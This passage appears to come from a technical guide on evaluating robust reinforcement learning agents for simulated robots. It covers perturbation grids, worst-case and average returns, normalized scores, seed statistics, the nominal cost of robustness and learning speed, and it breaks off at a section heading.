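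The torso range leaves out the nominal mass, and this is not a misprint. The ranges come from the M2TD3 paper, where Tanabe and colleagues note in an appendix that the original value lies outside the set for the two- and three-parameter Hopper. Every torso in the test is between 15 and 97 percent lighter than the one the nominal agent trained with, so a high score on this set is not evidence that an agent can carry extra weight.

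### Which parameters, and how many at once

Reusing the perturbation parameters of an earlier paper keeps an experimenter from choosing, even unintentionally, ones that suit the new method. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) reused parameters this way in the RMBPO preprint, *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*. They also released their trained policies and an evaluation script, so anyone can run a different sweep on the same agents.

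Reusing a set also carries over its oddities, as with the Hopper torso, and copies of a set can differ. "HalfCheetah 1" covers friction from 0.1 to 4.0 in the M2TD3 paper but only up to 3.0 in the RRLS list. Tanabe and colleagues tested both ranges, and the comparison between methods changed. On the wider range, domain randomization and M2TD3 had nearly the same worst-case return (3,190 and 3,140), but on the narrower one domain randomization was clearly ahead (6,760 against 5,270).

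Changing several parameters together makes the test much harder. Tanabe and colleagues trained ten TD3 agents on the nominal Hopper, where their mean return was 3,010, and then ran them on each test set.

| Test set for the same TD3 agents | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,840 | 2,970 |
| Friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 400 | 2,390 |
| Friction and torso mass | 210 | 1,540 |
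| Friction, torso mass and thigh mass | 140 | 1,150 |

Sweeping one parameter at a time shows which change causes a failure, but it misses failures that occur only when two parameters change together. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues vary one factor at a time in their main grid and add a separate test that combines several. On Hopper, that test changes friction, masses and motor strength, pushes the torso, adds noise to the torques and delays the actions. The combination lowered scores more than any single change did, and even the strongest algorithms fell below half of their nominal score. Chen and colleagues also found that a method does not reliably do best under the kind of change it was designed for. A sweep should therefore include at least one kind of change that the method does not target.

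### How wide to make the ranges

Results can depend heavily on where a perturbation range ends. In the first two rows of the TD3 table, raising the upper limit of friction from 2.0 to 3.0 cut the worst-case return from 2,840 to 400. The agents had no trouble at a friction of 0.1, which should be close to ice, and failed only on very high-friction floors.

The likely reason is that MuJoCo by default uses the larger of two touching surfaces' friction coefficients, and the standard Hopper's foot has a coefficient of 2.0. If the benchmark changes only the floor's coefficient, as the nominal value of 1.00 suggests, then every floor from 0.1 to 2.0 gives the same contact friction. The TD3 returns fit this explanation, since the worst-case, average and nominal values are almost equal on that range. Replaying one fixed sequence of actions in several cells before running a sweep is a useful way to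 check that the robot's motion changes.

Ranges are easiest to defend when they come from measurements. For their combined Hopper test, Chen and colleagues adapted ranges from a system for controlling real humanoid robots, with friction from 0.38 to 1.06 times nominal and masses from 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, they used the hardware's logs to set the delay between command and movement at 83 milliseconds. They made this the second of four levels, so the sweep includes both shorter and longer delays than the real robot's. Their main grid uses 0.6 to 1.4 times the nominal value for most locomotion settings, whereas RRLS lowers the mass of Hopper's torso to as little as 3 percent of nominal.

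Such extreme corners matter because the worst-case return can come from a single cell. In their paper on IWOCS, which builds its policy from a series of ordinary agents, Zouitine and colleagues found that nearly zero mass and friction was a worst case for the four-legged Ant. These settings made the robot's movement chaotic, which they think may have disrupted training. If no policy can control a robot in some cell, every agent gets a similar low return there, and the worst-case return no longer separates good agents from bad ones. An experimenter can check a suspicious cell by training an ordinary agent in it. If that agent also fails, the cell is probably too extreme to be informative, and the experimenter should report it separately or narrow the range before comparing methods.

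### Building the grid and running the policies

RRLS spaces its test values evenly along each parameter. Tanabe and colleagues did the same with ten values per parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 cells for one, two or three parameters. With even spacing, only three of the ten friction values between 0.1 and 3.0 are below the nominal 1.0, so the average return gives more than twice as much weight to high-friction floors as to low-friction ones. Spacing scale factors such as mass or friction evenly on a logarithmic scale gives halving and doubling the same weight.

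The worst value can be in the middle of a range, so testing only the ends can miss it. While M2TD3 trained on HalfCheetah, the friction value with the lowest return moved between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0, and 0.5 is close to the nominal 0.4.

The compute needed for a full grid grows quickly. With 1,000 cells, five episodes per cell and ten seeds, each method needs 50,000 episodes, which could take the slow post-hoc planner 52 days. RRLS allows five of Hopper's parameters to vary, and ten values of each would make 100,000 cells.

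An optimizer can search for the worst physics instead. IWOCS uses an evolutionary method, CMA-ES, which tests 100 settings in each of six generations, 600 in all, and moves toward those with the lowest returns. The optimizer is better at finding a failure between grid points, but it tests different settings for each agent and gives no average over the range. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed grid for the curves and the average, then run a search to check whether the grid's worst cell is close to the true worst.

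Within each cell, all agents should start from the same set of random initial states. Chen and colleagues pair episodes this way, with 20 per condition, so that a lucky start helps every agent equally.

The physics can also change during an episode. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose rod slowly wears, losing mass or stretching. A test for this case should let the parameter drift. RobustRLlib includes tests in which Hopper's motors run at 80 percent strength for a whole episode, weaken gradually to 80 percent, or cycle between 80 and 120 percent.

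Testing an agent against the adversary it trained with can be misleading. In RRLS, Hopper agents trained with NR-MDP, whose adversary alters part of each command, averaged 3,140 points against their own adversary but only 340 over the grid of friction and mass values. Learning to cope with one adversary had given them little protection against different physics. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses a stronger test, in which a new adversary trains against the finished policy. This can expose weaknesses that the original adversary never found, though the new adversary's disturbances may not resemble a physical change such as a heavier torso.

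### Worst-case return and average return

Let R₁, …, R_K be a policy's mean returns in the K cells of the grid. Then

worst-case return = min( R₁, …, R_K )

average return = ( R₁ + … + R_K ) / K

The average return is easy to estimate, but the minimum is biased downward. Suppose every cell has the same true return, and single-episode returns are normally distributed around it with standard deviation σ. With 1,000 cells and five episodes per cell, the lowest cell mean will be about 1.4σ too low by chance. With 30 episodes per cell, as Tanabe and colleagues used, it will be about 0.6σ too low. Worst-case returns are therefore comparable only if the grids and numbers of episodes match. Rerunning the worst cell with new episodes removes most of the bias.

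Worst-case return should be calculated by taking each training run's minimum across the sweep and then averaging over runs, because a real robot runs only one policy. If one run fails only at low friction, with a return of 500, another fails only at high friction, also with 500, and both collect 3,000 everywhere else, this method gives 500. Averaging the two curves first gives a minimum of 1,750, which is higher than either policy's return on its worst floor.

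CVaR over the cells is a useful summary between these extremes. For 1,000 cells and α = 0.1, it is the mean score of the 100 worst cells, so a single unusual corner cell affects it much less than it affects the worst-case score.

### The RRLS results

Zouitine and colleagues trained TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP on five robots for 5 million steps, with ten seeds each, and tested them on the three-parameter sets. They put the returns of different robots on a common scale with a *normalized score*:

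score = ( v − v_TD3 ) / | v_M2TD3 − v_TD3 |

Here v is a method's worst-case or average return, and v_TD3 and v_M2TD3 are the same quantity for TD3 and M2TD3. TD3 therefore always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it beats TD3. The table gives the scores averaged over the robots, along with Hopper's raw returns.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score | Hopper worst-case return | Hopper average return |
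|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 733 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 | 245 | 1,688 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 274 | 1,193 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | 170 | 276 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 | 6 | 340 |

M2TD3 and domain randomization swap ranks between the two scores, as their training objectives would suggest. Domain randomization might suit someone who will run thousands of slightly different robots and can tolerate a few failures, but someone with one robot that must not fall would look at the worst case.

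RARL beats TD3 on the worst-case score but loses to it on the average. The worst-case result is less impressive than it sounds, because when a policy does badly everywhere, its return can't fall much further in the worst cell. On Hopper, RARL's average return is 276, while a Hopper that stood still would collect about 1,000.

M2TD3's perfect worst-case score shows that it did better than TD3, but not that it succeeded. The score corresponds to a Hopper return of 274, so in M2TD3's worst cell the robot typically fell within about two seconds.

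Scores also vary widely between seeds. The standard deviation of the worst-case score, averaged over the five robots, is 1.16 for domain randomization and 1.01 for M2TD3. On Hopper, M2TD3 leads by 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.33. On HumanoidStandup, where a humanoid robot has to get up from the floor, it leads by 0.96, with a standard error of about 1.7. M2TD3 is clearly better in the worst case only on Ant, with a smaller and less certain advantage on the two-legged Walker. There is stronger evidence that domain randomization is better on average. Its lead is much larger than the noise on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, although chance could explain its small leads on Walker and HumanoidStandup.

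The results also depend on when training stops. On Walker, TD3 and domain randomization improved steeply at first, RARL settled only toward the end of the 5 million steps, and M2TD3 finished highest. Sweeping the same agents at 2 million steps could have ranked them differently.

Neither score measures the nominal return. The Hopper grid has no cell with the nominal torso, and on robots whose ranges include the nominal values, the nominal cell would make up only a thousandth of a 1,000-cell average. The nominal, average and worst-case returns can differ widely. Tanabe and colleagues' TD3 agents had a return of 3,010 in the nominal environment, 1,150 on average and 140 in the worst case. A sweep should include the nominal cell and report it separately, as RobustRLlib does.

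### Weaknesses of the normalized score

The unit of the normalized score is the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, which can be small or negative. On HumanoidStandup, the gap in worst-case return is 7,324 points, about 11 percent of TD3's return. The standard deviation of M2TD3's return was 24,317, which is 3.32 on the normalized scale. The noise on this robot dominates the average over all five robots.

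If M2TD3 does worse than TD3, the absolute value in the formula gives it a score of −1. This happened with the average return on the three-parameter Hopper, where Tanabe and colleagues measured 850 for M2TD3 and 1,150 for TD3. In RRLS, M2TD3 averaged 1,193 on the same set and TD3 averaged 733, so M2TD3 scored 1. Raw returns also differ between the papers. M2TD3's worst-case return on the three-parameter Ant is about 100 in one and 2,323 in the other. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared.

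The IWOCS paper shows how easily scores can be miscalculated. It takes its TD3 returns from the M2TD3 paper, which prints some returns in units of hundreds and others in units of thousands or more. On five of the eleven test sets, the published worst-case scores match the formula only if the TD3 return has the wrong power of ten. For the two-parameter Hopper, the published scores imply a TD3 return of 21, but the measured return was 210. On the two-parameter HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 should score −1 because its return of 65,000 is below TD3's 73,000. Correcting the five sets raises the average score of IWOCS with grid search only from 2.04 to roughly 2.35, but its score on the two-parameter Hopper rises from 6.52 to almost 10, and its score on the three-parameter Ant drops from 0.28 to about −3.

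Fixed reference points avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues use

score = 100 × ( R − R_min ) / ( R_max − R_min )

where R is the mean return, and R_min and R_max are the same for every method. For Hopper, they are the returns of a random policy (−20) and an expert (3,234). On this scale, the worst-case Hopper returns in RRLS become about 3 for TD3, 8 for domain randomization and 9 for M2TD3, out of 100. Whatever scale a paper uses, it should also publish the raw returns.

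### Seeds, intervals and the failures that matter

The number of independent training runs limits what any sweep can establish. The RMBPO preprint used three seeds, RobustRLlib five, and RRLS ten. Running more test episodes doesn't make up for having few training runs, because 1,000 episodes of one trained policy are still evidence about one run.

Papers also report different kinds of spread. The "±" in the tables by Tanabe and colleagues is a standard error, while in RRLS it is a standard deviation. With ten seeds, the standard deviation is 3.2 times the standard error, so the same results would look noisier in RRLS. The IWOCS paper appears to mix the two in one table. It copies the standard errors of the earlier methods but describes its own spreads as standard deviations.

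A *bootstrapped confidence interval* is computed by resampling the observed returns, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. For ten runs, the experimenter draws ten returns from the ten observed, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of means, and the middle 95 percent is the interval. The experimenter should draw whole training runs, because drawing single episodes treats episodes of the same policy as independent and makes the interval much too narrow. The interval is still too narrow with only a few runs, such as RMBPO's three.

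Statistical guidelines for reinforcement learning published in 2021 recommend these intervals together with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest, so that one unusual run has less effect on a comparison. Herremans and colleagues used the intervals but reported ordinary means, arguing that discarding outliers can make a policy look too robust. For example, if six of eight runs collect 3,000 points and two fall early and collect 300, the mean is 2,325. The interquartile mean is 3,000 because it drops both failures, which a robustness test is meant to find.

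A mean can also hide failures. One agent might collect 2,000 points in every episode, while another collects 2,900 in two thirds of them and 200 in the rest. Both average 2,000. A *cumulative plot* distinguishes them by showing the fraction of episodes with a return of x or less, for each x. At x = 1,000, the first agent's curve is at 0 and the second's is at one third. A robust agent's curve should stay low on the left. If one agent's curve is never above another's, its mean, CVaR and worst episode are all at least as good. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how serious a fall is.

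A cumulative plot that pools all cells does not show which physics settings caused the failures, so it should appear next to a curve of return against friction or mass, or a color map of the grid when two parameters change at once.

### Tuning on some perturbations and reporting on others

The post-hoc planner's radius may have been tuned on the test conditions, and the same concern applies to any robust method. If the experimenter picks the setting with the best return on the test grid, the reported result is partly due to that selection.

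IWOCS, for example, explicitly tunes a threshold on the same parameter range that the final test uses. The threshold determines whether each of its agents has learned the current physics well enough to act. For each new agent, the algorithm tries ten thresholds and keeps the one with the best worst-case return over that range. This is legitimate for someone who knows the range a robot will meet, but the test score doesn't show how IWOCS performs outside that range.

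The remedy is to tune on one set of perturbations and report on another. For RMBPO on Hopper, an experimenter could choose η using torso masses of 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal, train new agents with that η and new seeds, and report returns under changed friction, gravity and motor strength. Holding out whole parameters is a stricter test than holding out a few masses, because an agent that performs well at 1.2 times the nominal mass will probably also perform well at 1.15. The experimenter should tune the baselines the same way, including the range for domain randomization, and decide in advance which training checkpoint to test, since picking the one that did best in the sweep is also tuning on the test.

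Chen and colleagues apply part of this rule in their tests of more advanced robots. For a humanoid trained with link masses from 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal and friction from 0.2 to 1.1, the test includes a mass of 1.5 times nominal and a friction of 0.1. Other test conditions lie inside the training ranges or at their edges, so the results show how performance changes as the physics moves outside those ranges.

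### Newer benchmarks

RRLS tests changes in dynamics and forces, but a robot can also fail because of a noisy sensor or a delayed command. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers a wider range of control and robotics tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, it tests changes in observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, as well as combinations of them. RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, adds delays and has 273 test configurations. Across its main grid, both robust and standard methods scored lower as the changes became more severe, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points out of 100 under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe.

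For a model-based agent, the choice of benchmark also depends on which robots its learned model can handle. RRLS and the main grid of RobustRLlib both include Hopper and Walker, so an experimenter can run RMBPO and MBPO on either benchmark without designing a new task. Neither benchmark's published results include RMBPO or MBPO, so the experimenter would have to train both and run every baseline on the same grid.

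## Measuring the cost in the training environment

A perturbation sweep shows how much return a robust agent keeps when the physics changes. The nominal cost is the return it gives up when the physics stays the same. With π₀ for the non-robust counterpart and π_R for the robust agent,

C = J(π₀, P₀) − J(π_R, P₀)

### Why the true cost cannot be negative

If π₀ is optimal under P₀, then J(π₀, P₀) ≥ J(π, P₀) for every policy π, including π_R, so C ≥ 0.

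The argument also covers robust agents that have a memory or plan ahead, because in an ordinary MDP no policy can do better than the best fixed rule from states to actions. So a robust agent that truly beats its non-robust counterpart in the nominal environment shows only that the counterpart was not optimal there. A better non-robust agent exists, and the robust agent cannot outperform it in that environment.

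"Optimal" must mean optimal for the return that the experimenter reports, but often it does not, because agents usually train on discounted return while papers report the plain sum of rewards over an episode. In an invented example with γ = 0.99, a steady Hopper gait earns 4.0 points per step and never falls, while a hasty gait earns 4.3 but falls with probability 0.0005 at each step. The hasty gait has the higher discounted return (410 against 400), so a perfectly trained agent would choose it. Over a 1,000-step episode, however, the hasty gait collects about 3,400 points on average and the steady gait 4,000. A robust agent that learned the steady gait would appear to have a nominal cost of −600, even though the non-robust agent had solved its own training problem perfectly.

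### Why some robust agents beat their counterparts

Negative costs have been reported since *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, in which a second agent learns to push the robot. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, its non-robust counterpart. The table gives the nominal return of the best policy from each group.

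| Task | TRPO | RARL | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | 4 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | −351 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | −436 |

In the training environment, RARL's mean score over all 50 policies was higher than the baseline's on every task except the easy InvertedPendulum. On Hopper, however, its best run scored slightly lower than the baseline's, so the adversary seems to have made good runs more common there without improving the best one. Someone who trains 50 agents and keeps the best would therefore lose 24 points by using RARL, while someone who trains a single agent would expect to gain.

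One cause of a negative cost is a poor local optimum, a way of moving that small changes to the policy cannot improve although a much better one exists. Pinto and colleagues note that on Walker2d only a small fraction of runs produces a stable walk. An adversary can add exploration by pushing the robot into positions that it would rarely reach by itself, and the policy has to learn to recover from them.

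An adversary can also act as a regularizer. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let an adversary interfere with the agent's actions during training. Returns improved even without perturbations at test time, which they interpret as implicit regularization. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reported that its action-robust version of PPO beat the baselines both under nominal conditions and under attack. According to *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a policy computed from an estimated model can be over-sensitive to errors in the estimate, and robust MDPs reduce this sensitivity. A pessimistic model may thus raise a model-based agent's nominal return by keeping the policy from exploiting overly optimistic predictions.

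Too few training steps can have the same effect, especially if the non-robust counterpart gets fewer than the robust agent. In the RobustRLlib benchmark, Chen and colleagues train PPO for 2 million steps and ATLA, a PPO-based method whose adversary falsifies the agent's observations, for about 5 million, following the budgets in ATLA's original experiments. If ATLA has the higher nominal return, the roughly 3 million extra steps could explain it.

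Finally, the measured cost can be negative by chance. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) tests robust controllers on linear-quadratic problems, in which the next state depends linearly on the state and action and the penalty is quadratic. A formula gives the optimal nominal controller exactly, so the true nominal cost can't be negative. In one of eight settings, the measured cost was still −0.006, with a stated error of 0.010, which is consistent with a true cost of about zero.

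### Weighing the cost against the gain

Suppose, in another invented example, that a robot has two gaits and the floor has either normal or low friction.

| Gait | Normal friction | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3,000 | 900 |
| Slow | 2,600 | 2,200 |

The non-robust agent learns the fast gait and the robust agent the slow one. The nominal cost is 3,000 − 2,600 = 400, and the worst-case gain is 2,200 − 900 = 1,300. If the floor has low friction with probability p, the slow gait has the higher expected return when

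1,300p > 400(1 − p)

which means p > 400/1,700, or about 24 percent. In general, for a nominal cost C and a worst-case gain G, the break-even probability is C/(C + G). With more than two possible floors, p is the probability that the physics is whatever is worst for the agent in use, and the formula assumes that it is nominal the rest of the time.

Averaging over a grid also assigns probabilities to the cells, even if the experimenter never chose them. The mean of the two columns gives low friction a 50 percent chance, and it favors the slow gait (2,400 against 1,950 for the fast one). For a robot that meets a slippery floor one day in ten, the fast gait is better (2,790 against 2,560).

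### When the cost is small and when it is large

Robustness does not lower the return in the training environment if one policy is the best across the whole uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an exactly solved example in which an operator decides when to repair a deteriorating machine. The model has ten states and two actions, and returns are scaled so that the best nominal return is 100. For one uncertainty set, the robust policy was always identical to the nominal one. Its worst-case return fell to 90.0 at the largest deviation tested, but no other policy could do better in the worst case.

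That uncertainty set builds all the transition probabilities from twelve shared components, so the adversary cannot change one state without affecting others. With an s-rectangular set, which lets the adversary choose separately in each state, the robust policy did lose nominal return. At the largest deviation, 0.09 in any one probability, it lost 2.2 points of nominal return and gained 1.2 in the worst case. The worst case would need a probability of about 65 percent for the robust policy to break even, and about 82 percent at the smallest deviation (0.05). Few operators would accept that trade, so robustness was not worthwhile here against the less constrained adversary.

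A robust policy also gives up little return in the nominal environment when several policies there are almost equally good. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) constructs a problem in which going left is optimal under the nominal dynamics but much worse than going right under slightly different ones. Going right is optimal under the changed dynamics and within a small ε of optimal under the nominal ones, so choosing it loses at most ε of nominal return, however large the gain. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the worst-case gain can be of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible return. In such a problem, the nominally optimal policy does about as badly in the worst case as an arbitrary policy.

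If a policy can change gradually, a small move away from the nominal optimum also loses almost no nominal return, because that return is at its maximum there, but the move can immediately raise the return under changed physics. Suppose the two gaits are the ends of a continuous range, with caution c running from 0 (fast) to 1 (slow). Let the return be 3,000 − 400c² at normal friction and 900 + 1,300c at low friction. Compared with the fast gait, a gait with c = 0.5 then lowers the nominal return by only 100 and raises the worst-case return by 650, which is half the slow gait's gain for a quarter of its loss.

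The linear-quadratic controllers behaved similarly. In five dimensions, the weaker of two robustness settings gave about 60 percent of the stronger setting's worst-case improvement with about 15 percent of its loss in nominal performance. Walking robots may not have such a favorable trade-off, because a robot whose gait is halfway between two stable gaits may fall.

The return of the non-robust agent limits how large the cost can be. Write W(π) for the worst-case return of π over a set of physics that includes P₀. An agent's nominal return is never below its worst-case return, so J(π_R, P₀) ≥ W(π_R) = W(π₀) + G, and therefore

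C ≤ ( J(π₀, P₀) − W(π₀) ) − G

The cost of robustness in the training environment can be at most the non-robust agent's drop in return from nominal to worst-case physics, minus the robust agent's gain in worst-case return, G. For the two gaits the drop is 2,100, so a robust agent with a gain of 1,300 could have a cost of at most 800. If the measured cost is larger than the whole drop, G must be negative, and the robust agent has failed at the worst-case objective it trained for. This check does not apply to the three-parameter Hopper grid in RRLS, because that grid leaves out the nominal torso mass.

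*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the optimal average reward per step in the nominal environment exceeds the robust optimum by at most σH₀, where σ is the size of the uncertainty set and H₀ depends on the nominal problem. By the same reasoning, a robust-optimal policy loses at most σH₀ in average reward in the nominal environment. If σH₀ is below the error the designer can tolerate, some nominally optimal policy is already robust enough.

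### Three problems with known optima

In most experiments, nobody knows the best nominal return or the best worst-case return. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) presents three problems, with three to six states, in which both are known exactly. Return in these problems is the average reward per step over unlimited time.

The smallest problem has a single decision, between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a permanent reward of 1 per step with probability 0.4 and to nothing otherwise. The risky action leads to the same reward with a nominal probability of 0.5, but the true probability may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The nominal optimum is therefore the risky action, and the robust optimum is the safe one. The other two problems also offer a choice between a risky action and a steadier one.

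| Problem | Nominal policy: nominal, worst case | Robust policy: nominal, worst case | Nominal cost | Worst-case gain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak into a good state | 1.5, −2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Periodic rewards | 0, −1 | −0.075, −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 7.5% |
| Safe or risky | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

The optima are exact, so these costs contain no training error and come entirely from the difference in objective. Because Wang and Atia designed the problems to make the nominal optimum a bad choice in the worst case, the table proves that the conflict can exist but not that it is common.

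In the leak problem, the robust policy's worst case is also an extreme point, a leak rate of exactly zero. The policy waits for the system to leak into a good state, so it earns 0 at that rate but eventually earns 1 per step at any positive rate. If the zero rate were excluded, the worst-case gain would be 3 and the break-even probability 14 percent.

An unfinished non-robust agent can also distort the measured cost of robustness, even in a six-state problem. Wang and Atia ran a nominal and a robust planning algorithm with budgets of up to 16,384 iterations in each of two phases. In the periodic problem, the nominal planner picked the steady action with budgets of one to three iterations and the risky one with four or more. At three iterations, both planners picked the steady action, so a comparison would have found no nominal cost and no worst-case gain from robustness.

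### Three sources of cost

With trained neural networks, the measured cost mixes the price of the objective with the training errors of two agents. Let J* be the best possible nominal return and J_R the nominal return of a perfect robust agent. Then

C = ( J* − J_R ) + ( J_R − J(π_R, P₀) ) − ( J* − J(π₀, P₀) )

The measured cost is the return lost to the robust objective, plus the robust agent's training shortfall, minus the counterpart's training shortfall. In the two-gait example, J* is 3,000 and J_R is 2,600, so the objective loses 400. If the trained robust agent reaches 2,550 and the trained counterpart only 2,500, the measured cost is 400 + 50 − 500 = −50. It is negative because the counterpart's training shortfall is larger than the other two terms combined.

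**A different objective** is the only source of lost return that remains after perfect training. Isolating it requires good estimates of J* and J_R, from either exact solutions or much stronger reference agents. In a small tabular problem, dynamic programming gives J*. J_R can be much harder to find, since an optimal robust policy may need to change its rule over time even when only two dynamics are possible, as Grand-Clément proves. For a MuJoCo robot, SAC trained for several million steps in the nominal simulator can stand in for J*, and a long run of M2TD3, which trains against the worst physical parameters, can stand in for J_R. Both stand-ins are imperfect. For example, if the SAC run is stuck at a slow gait, the estimated loss from the different objective will be too small.

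**Unstable minimax training** lowers the return because the agent and the adversary keep changing in response to each other. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces bias the training data and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent the robot from ever achieving its task. The test is to train the robust and non-robust agents for, say, two or three times as long as usual and plot their nominal returns at regular checkpoints. If the gap between them shrinks steadily, it came from unfinished training. If the robust agent's return keeps rising and collapsing, its training is unstable. If both curves are flat and the gap remains, the cause is the objective or the imagined data.

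The longer runs need a new sweep across the changed physics as well as a new nominal score. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) found that training the non-robust agent on many more samples did not improve it and could make it worse, because it overfitted to the nominal environment. The paper's robust agents were competitive with the non-robust agent in the nominal environment.

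**Distorted imagined data** affects only agents that learn inside a model. Herremans and colleagues report, for example, that RMBPO sometimes had a lower nominal return than MBPO. Running RMBPO with η = 0 shows how much of this loss comes from its second network alone. The adversary can also generate transitions that no change in mass or friction would produce. Setting η = 0 removes these transitions along with the robust objective, so it cannot separate their effects. To detect such transitions, the experimenter can compare how much nominal return RMBPO and M2TD3 each lose relative to their non-robust counterparts. If RMBPO loses much more and gains no more under changed physics, the extra loss probably comes from guarding against impossible physics.

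### What to report

A comparison should give three returns for each agent, with intervals for the returns and their differences. The numbers below extend the two-gait example to ten training runs per agent, with 95 percent intervals. The assumed standard deviation between runs is 400 for the worst-case return and 300 for the other two.

| | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
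| Non-robust counterpart | 3,000 ± 210 | 900 ± 290 | 1,950 ± 210 |
| Robust agent | 2,600 ± 210 | 2,200 ± 290 | 2,400 ± 210 |
| Difference (robust minus counterpart) | −400 ± 280 | +1,300 ± 380 | +450 ± 280 |

The interval for the difference matters most, and checking whether the two agents' intervals overlap is not a reliable way to judge it. Here the nominal intervals overlap (2,790 to 3,210 and 2,390 to 2,810), yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. It is still wide, from 120 to 680, and this uncertainty in the nominal cost alone moves the break-even probability from about 8 to 34 percent.

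The ± on the nominal cost needs to describe variation between training runs. The standard deviations in the RARL table are for the single best policy of each group, so they don't show how much the nominal cost would change if someone repeated the training.

Next to the table, the report should state the number of real steps for each agent, the tested parameter ranges and whether the return is discounted. It should also describe the nominal environment exactly, including any noise on the actions.

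The rule for choosing the final policy must also be the same for both agents. Chen and colleagues test the last checkpoint of every method except the offline algorithm RFQI, for which they use its own rule of selecting the best checkpoint. If only the robust agent were tested at its best checkpoint, its performance loss in the training environment would look smaller than it is.

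## Measuring the cost in learning speed

The nominal cost is measured after training, so it misses the extra experience a robust agent may have needed to reach the same return as its non-robust counterpart, which can be substantial. On Ant, MBPO needed a tenth as many real steps as soft actor-critic. If an adversary doubled MBPO's requirement, the robust agent would still need only a fifth as many steps as soft actor-critic, but with a tenfold increase the learned model would no longer reduce the number of real steps.

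### What to plot

The experimenter pauses training at regular intervals, say every 5,000 real steps on Hopper, freezes the policy, and runs it in the nominal environment and in a small grid of environments with changed physics. This gives two curves per agent, nominal return and worst-case return, plotted against real environment steps. The step count should include the random actions that many algorithms take at the start and any steps on which an adversary acts. Test episodes don't count as long as the algorithm doesn't learn from them or use them to pick a checkpoint.

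Learning curves show differences in speed that a comparison of finished agents misses. RMBPO and MBPO both trained on Hopper for 125,000 steps, but one could have reached its final return at 60,000 steps and the other at 120,000. The curves in RRLS, for example, show that RARL settled only toward the end of training on Walker.

The number of steps to a fixed threshold reduces a learning curve to one figure, but the threshold must be chosen carefully. In the two-gait example, a perfectly trained robust agent collects 2,600 points on a normal floor. It never reaches a threshold of 2,800 because of the return it gives up for robustness, however fast it learns, so a threshold of 2,000 is a better measure of speed. A second threshold, on worst-case return, shows how soon each agent becomes robust, if it ever does. Returns under adversarial training can rise and then collapse, so a crossing should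 count only if the agent stays above the threshold for several checkpoints.

Some runs never reach the threshold. Suppose that four of ten robust agents reach it at 60,000 steps and the other six fail to reach it in 125,000, while all ten non-robust agents reach it at 80,000. Averaging only the successful runs makes the robust method look faster. If each failure is counted as "more than 125,000", the median over all ten robust runs is also more than 125,000, which is slower than the non-robust median of 80,000.

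### Equal steps and equal time

Computing time belongs in a separate plot because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose a model-based agent learns Hopper in 100,000 real steps with 0.2 seconds of computing per step, while a model-free agent needs a million steps at 0.005 seconds each. In a simulator where the physics takes almost no time, the model-based agent finishes in 5.6 hours and the model-free agent in 1.4. On a physical robot with 0.008-second steps, the model-based agent needs 13 minutes of robot time and the model-free agent needs 2.2 hours. The better choice depends on whether robot time or processor time is scarcer.

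A robust method can need more computing without needing more real steps, or the reverse. RMBPO trains a second network, so it uses more computing per real step than MBPO even if it needs no more steps. The post-hoc planner adds no real steps to training, but it needs extra computing whenever the agent acts. Computing times are comparable only when measured on the same processor with the same number of parallel simulators.

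### Why worst-case training can slow learning

Suppose a Hopper agent's transition model has been trained on many short hops and very few long ones. Using the model, the agent estimates the value of a short hop at between 288 and 292 and that of a long hop at between 250 and 350. If the agent compares the low ends of these ranges, it takes the short hop, 288 against 250. It then collects no data on long hops, so their range never narrows and the agent never learns that their true value is 320. If it compares the high ends instead, it tries the long hop, and a few attempts are enough to show that the long hop is better.

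The slowdown comes from pessimism about *epistemic uncertainty*, which more nominal data would remove, unlike dynamics misspecification. A robust agent should guard against changes in floor friction but still explore long hops, and many methods do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. RMBPO's adversary, for example, shifts predictions furthest where the network predicts a wide spread, and early in training some of that spread comes from a lack of data.

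### An optimistic agent and a pessimistic adversary

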